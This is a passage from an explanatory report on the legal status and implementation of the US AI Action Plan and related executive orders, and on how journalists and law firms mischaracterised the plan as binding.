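If NTIA imposes the condition, states will probably challenge it. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Trump seems to have anticipated the second requirement, because he ordered NTIA to describe how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects. Skeptics of the order consider this link weak, and a court would also ask whether Congress had authorized NTIA to add the condition.

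An earlier change to BEAD has already run into a procedural problem. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined whether NTIA had complied with the Congressional Review Act when it rewrote BEAD's rules in a policy notice. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, where both chambers can vote to overturn them. GAO found that NTIA had unilaterally changed key requirements, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). A notice about AI laws could well raise the same compliance question.

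States can also accept BEAD funding while disputing its conditions, as California did in November 2026 over conditions that affected its net neutrality rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). A state with an AI law on Commerce's list could try the same thing, though California's dispute was not about AI.

### What Congress has done

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that Order 14365 had called for, and asked Congress for a single national standard. The recommendations had no more legal force than the plan and did not change state laws.

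In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower than Trump's executive actions. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases.

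On November 19, Trahan proposed a further change that she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in force. Many of the laws Trump objects to would therefore remain, since a law he considers onerous is likely to be stricter than the federal minimum.

No preemption bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

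States have kept passing AI laws, and 29 had done so by about mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press. Its analysis suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. If so, the order has had some political effect on state legislatures, though it has not voided any statutes.

### Recommendations that needed no new law

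Other recommendations were much easier to carry out. In late September 2025, OSTP asked for comments on regulations that hinder AI, as the plan recommended. The plan also recommended that agencies revise or repeal such regulations, which is harder because each change usually requires a formal rulemaking. In his January testimony, Kratsios did not name any regulation that an agency had repealed as a result.

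The Commerce Department's AI standards center also followed the plan's recommendation when it evaluated a Chinese model. Obernolte, who chaired the January hearing, praised the center's fall 2025 report on the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The center already had the power to test the models and publish the results, but its report did not oblige any American company to stop using the models.

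The plan's advice on diplomacy needed no legislation either. It recommended that American officials oppose burdensome AI rules in international bodies. Kratsios, himself an administration official, testified that they were pushing back against "global AI governance" at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere, but he gave no example of a proposal they had defeated.

Progress on the AI information-sharing center seems to have been slower. The plan recommended, without setting a deadline, that the Department of Homeland Security set up a center where companies and agencies could warn one another about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. Almost sixteen months later, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicted that Congress would ask about the status of efforts to create it. The firm also expected questions about staffing and budget cuts at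 the cybersecurity agency responsible. The department has long run programs of this kind, so a shortage of people or money is a more likely obstacle than a lack of legal power.

It is hard to say what share of the plan the government has carried out. Kratsios told the committee that there had been "tremendous progress" and that his team was coordinating "implementation milestones", but his written testimony does not include a count of completed actions. Even with a count, the share would depend heavily on the method, since counting each action as one item would give the request for comments the same weight as the repeal of a regulation.

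### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The plan recommended that the government evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that required agencies to carry out part of this recommendation but allowed developers to refuse to take part.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, encourages developers to let the government examine powerful models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies had to design the arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Pillsbury, another law firm, says this period comes before the developer shares the model with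 other "trusted partners", whereas the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says access may begin up to 30 days before the broader release.

Trump also specified that the order does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A developer does not violate the order by releasing a model without showing it to the government.

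The agencies, however, had to finish the framework within 60 days, by August 1. The administration had finished it by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents.

A company that agrees to take part may still acquire legal duties. If it signs an agreement with an agency on access or confidentiality, the terms could be enforceable as a contract. Public promises also carry some risk, because the FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as deceptive. WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

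## How the plan was reported

Most journalists and lawyers who wrote about the plan in its first week described it as a set of proposals or recommendations. Imprecise verbs were more common than outright errors about its legal status, and some of the imprecise wording came from the White House.

### "Recommended" becomes "will take"

In its July 23 release, the White House cited over 90 policy actions "that the Trump Administration will take in the coming weeks and months". The plan lists the same actions as recommendations. Its introduction, which the think tank CNAS (2025) reproduced, has the more cautious wording, recommendations "that this Administration can deliver".

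"Will take" is a political promise, and an administration can promise to do something that no law requires. The release therefore did not misstate the law, but people who read only the release would not have learned that three advisers were making recommendations.

The plan set no binding deadline, which left officials room to give different timetables. On a call with reporters that morning, Kratsios said agencies could complete all the actions in six months to a year, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias*. Axios reported that officials thought they could meet the plan's goals before Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Dean Ball, who had worked on the text, looked forward to "operationalizing this plan over the weeks, months, and years to come".

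The law firm Katten repeated the White House's "will take" sentence almost word for word. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary technical standards, went further in *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) and described the actions as "to be enacted in the coming months".

On July 24 the White House published a collection of praise from companies and trade groups, which described the plan in different terms. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed "key directives for agencies", while the American Innovators Network welcomed "guidelines and recommendations". Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, asked Congress to "codify these efforts", which implies that they were not yet in statute.

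### The first two days of news coverage

The Associated Press worded its reports carefully. On the afternoon of July 23, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) wrote in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ ditches Biden guardrails, ‘red tape’* that Trump was "proposing" to cut environmental regulations and that the plan "recommends" that agencies consider a state's AI rules. In the evening version, *Trump reveals ‘AI Action Plan’ shaped by tech lobbyists*, O'Brien, Swenson and Binkley (2025) added that Trump had signed three orders "to deliver on the plan", which describes the relationship between the documents well.

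ABC's Good Morning America called the plan "a sweeping set of policy proposals". CBS News called it a "strategic plan" and mentioned the orders separately. In the trade press, SiliconANGLE's *White House releases broad set of AI policy recommendations* (2025) described the plan as "a policy paper with more than 90 recommendations".

Bloomberg's story was less consistent. In *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*, Lai (2025) wrote that the "blueprint recommends" faster permitting, but also called the plan "new guidelines" and the administration's "most significant policy directive" on AI. Guidelines from the Office of Management and Budget can bind agencies, so "new guidelines" could mislead readers who know how the government works.

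Before the signing ceremony, Axios published one of the clearest short accounts of the plan, describing it as "largely about messaging" and reporting that Trump would sign orders "to give agency directives". However, the article merged two recommendations when it reported that conflict with the Communications Act could become a basis for denying a state money. The plan lists the FCC's review of state rules and the advice on funding in separate bullets, and neither refers to the other.

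### Calling the plan an order or a law

Among news outlets, India's The Tribune came closest to calling the plan an executive order. On July 24, it ran a story from the news agency ANI with a headline that combined the plan's name with the news that Trump had signed an executive order. The story opened with the order on AI procurement and then listed "key policies in the AI Action Plan", without explaining that the order and the plan were separate documents. It is hard to find a major American outlet that clearly called the plan an executive order, or any news report that called it a law.

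Reference works come closer to mistaking the plan for an executive order, because they have to fit it into fixed categories. The summary box in one widely used online encyclopedia names Trump as President and gives the entry "Signed: July 23, 2025". Trump signed three executive orders that day, but his advisers signed the plan's introduction. The article's text correctly calls the plan a "policy blueprint". The AI Law Wiki, a smaller reference site, states that the plan "is not itself an executive order".

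The "Enacted" label in AGORA is easier to defend. Screeners for the database must choose among "Proposed", "Enacted" and "Defunct". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA defines an "Enacted" document as one that the responsible body has officially approved and finalized, and that "is in or will be entering into effect". The database also covers standards and agency strategies, which Congress never votes on. The White House had finished and published the plan, so neither "Proposed" nor "Defunct" would have fit.

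The label fits AGORA's own definition, although it is odd to call recommendations "in effect". But the plan's page shows the word without the definition, next to a statement that the federal government "enacted" the document. Most people would take that to mean an act of Congress.

A second label showing whether a document is binding would fix this. The MIT AI Risk Repository has used a language model to sort AGORA's documents into binding "hard law", nonbinding "soft law" and a category for the rest. It treats legislative status separately, so a document can be both enacted and soft law.

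### Crediting the plan with what an order did

This mistake is easier to find, especially on the subject of "woke AI", where the plan and Order 14319 overlap most. Meyer, Newby and colleagues wrote in *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*, an undated client alert from the law firm Fenwick, that the plan "requires federal agencies to procure only" truthful and ideologically neutral models, but that requirement is in the order. They also wrote that OMB had 90 days to issue guidance, when the order allowed 120. Further down, they correctly explained that the order had put a "recommended policy action" into effect, but clients who read only the summary might have missed this.

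On July 24, 2025, the law firm Marshall Gerstein wrote in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* that the plan "revokes several Biden-era climate and AI safety regulations" and described it as aiming to enforce the "Unbiased AI Principles". But the plan revoked nothing, and the principles appear in Executive Order 14319.

Among the larger news outlets, Axios came closest to this mistake. Its *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025), published on July 24, reported that under the plan and the order, any model an agency buys "must promote 'ideological neutrality'", and called this a "requirement". The sentence was not plainly wrong, because it named both documents. The evening before, Axios (2025) had attributed the measure to the order alone. Crouse (2025) did the same in *Trump Exec Order Mandates No ‘Woke’ AI in Government*, a trade press report that used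 "mandating" for the order and "pushes for" for the plan.

The difference matters to a company that wants to sell a model to the government, because the plan has one sentence on the subject, while the deadlines, exemptions and penalties are all in the order or in OMB's guidance on it.

### Turning "recommends" into "requires"

Some lawyers correctly described the plan as nonbinding but also used verbs that implied it was binding. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), a client alert of July 25, twice calls the plan "nonbinding". It also says that agencies "are directed to accelerate AI innovation" and that the plan "specifically requires" the Commerce Department to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, although the plan only recommends that revision.

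McDermott still gave sound practical advice. The firm suggested that companies whose contracts oblige them to follow NIST's framework watch for changes, which made sense whether Commerce had to revise the framework or only might. The alert also predicted binding executive orders "in the coming days", although Trump had signed them two days earlier, so the lawyers had probably drafted it before the signing.

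Other firms avoided the contradiction. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and AI Executive Orders* (National Law Review, 2025) used "recommends" for the plan and "directs" for the orders. Lowenstein Sandler called the plan "not self-executing" and said agencies would have to act before its initiatives could move forward. Latham & Watkins, which had called the plan not formally binding, warned that its policies would probably impose new obligations on AI developers "if implemented".

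Two trade publications also told general readers that the plan was not binding. TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives* called it "not a binding document or a formal roadmap", but said it was likely to shape later policy. Glover (2025), in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect*, wrote on August 6 that none of the suggestions were "legally binding yet" and contrasted them with "three enforceable executive orders", though only the President and his officials can enforce those orders.

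### Whether "directs" is fair shorthand

Some reports used verbs stronger than "recommends", most often "directs". In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a report for a privacy professionals' association, Andrews wrote that the plan "directs" OMB, "recommends" that the FCC evaluate state rules and "charges" the intelligence director's office with publishing a standard. All three were recommendations. Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* described the plan as "instructing" agencies to consider state AI laws, and named OSTP as the lead agency, though the plan names OMB. Even a Tech Policy Press analysis that questioned the plan's legality said the plan "directs agencies" to limit funding.

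The word "directed" is defensible, since agencies usually do what the White House asks. In some cases, the adviser making the recommendation also ran the agency receiving it. Kratsios, for example, ran OSTP and signed the plan, which recommended that OSTP ask the public about burdensome regulations. It would be pedantic to object if a reporter wrote that the plan directed his office to do so.

The defense is weaker for the plan as a whole, mainly because Trump issued real directives on the same day. FedScoop reported that Order 14319 "directs" OMB to issue guidance and, in the next paragraph, that the plan "also directs" Commerce and NIST to revise the risk framework. It used the same verb for both, although OMB had a legal duty and a deadline and Commerce and NIST had neither. "Directs" is also a poor fit for the FCC and the FTC, which Congress set up to be partly independent of the White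 House. "Urges" or "asks" would have been more accurate and just as short.

"Requires" is harder to excuse, because it asserts a duty that the plan did not create.

### Saying that the plan banned state AI laws

No major outlet seems to have reported that the plan itself banned state AI laws, though some headlines suggested it had. On July 23, The Verge published Field's *Trump is bringing back the AI law moratorium*. The line below the headline was more accurate, saying that states "could be barred from certain funding". Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025) attributed the comparison with the failed moratorium to the plan's opponents. Gettysburg Connection's *Trump’s AI Action Plan removes ‘red tape’ for AI developers* stated in its headline that the plan "punishes states that act alone", which implied that the punishment had begun.

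The comparison with the moratorium had some basis. Andrews recounts that the moratorium's supporters had tied it to broadband money before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. Both proposals used federal funds to discourage state regulation. But the moratorium would have been part of a statute, while the plan gave agencies advice about AI-related funding, and a state that ignored the plan kept its law.

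At the launch event, Trump called for a federal standard that "supersedes all states". This went well beyond the plan and made it harder to tell what the plan itself proposed. Axios reported that the plan did not directly address preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) was also precise, using "proposes" in the headline and "could lose federal funding" in the first sentence.

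### How common the misconception is

No survey or fact-check appears to have measured how many people mistakenly think the plan is law. Press coverage is a poor guide to the number, because a law firm's alert that wrongly describes the plan as law may mislead nobody, while a headline with the same error can mislead people who never open the article.

A useful poll would have to ask about the plan and the executive orders separately. A respondent who says that Trump ordered agencies to buy neutral AI is correctly describing Executive Order 14319, but may never have heard of the plan.
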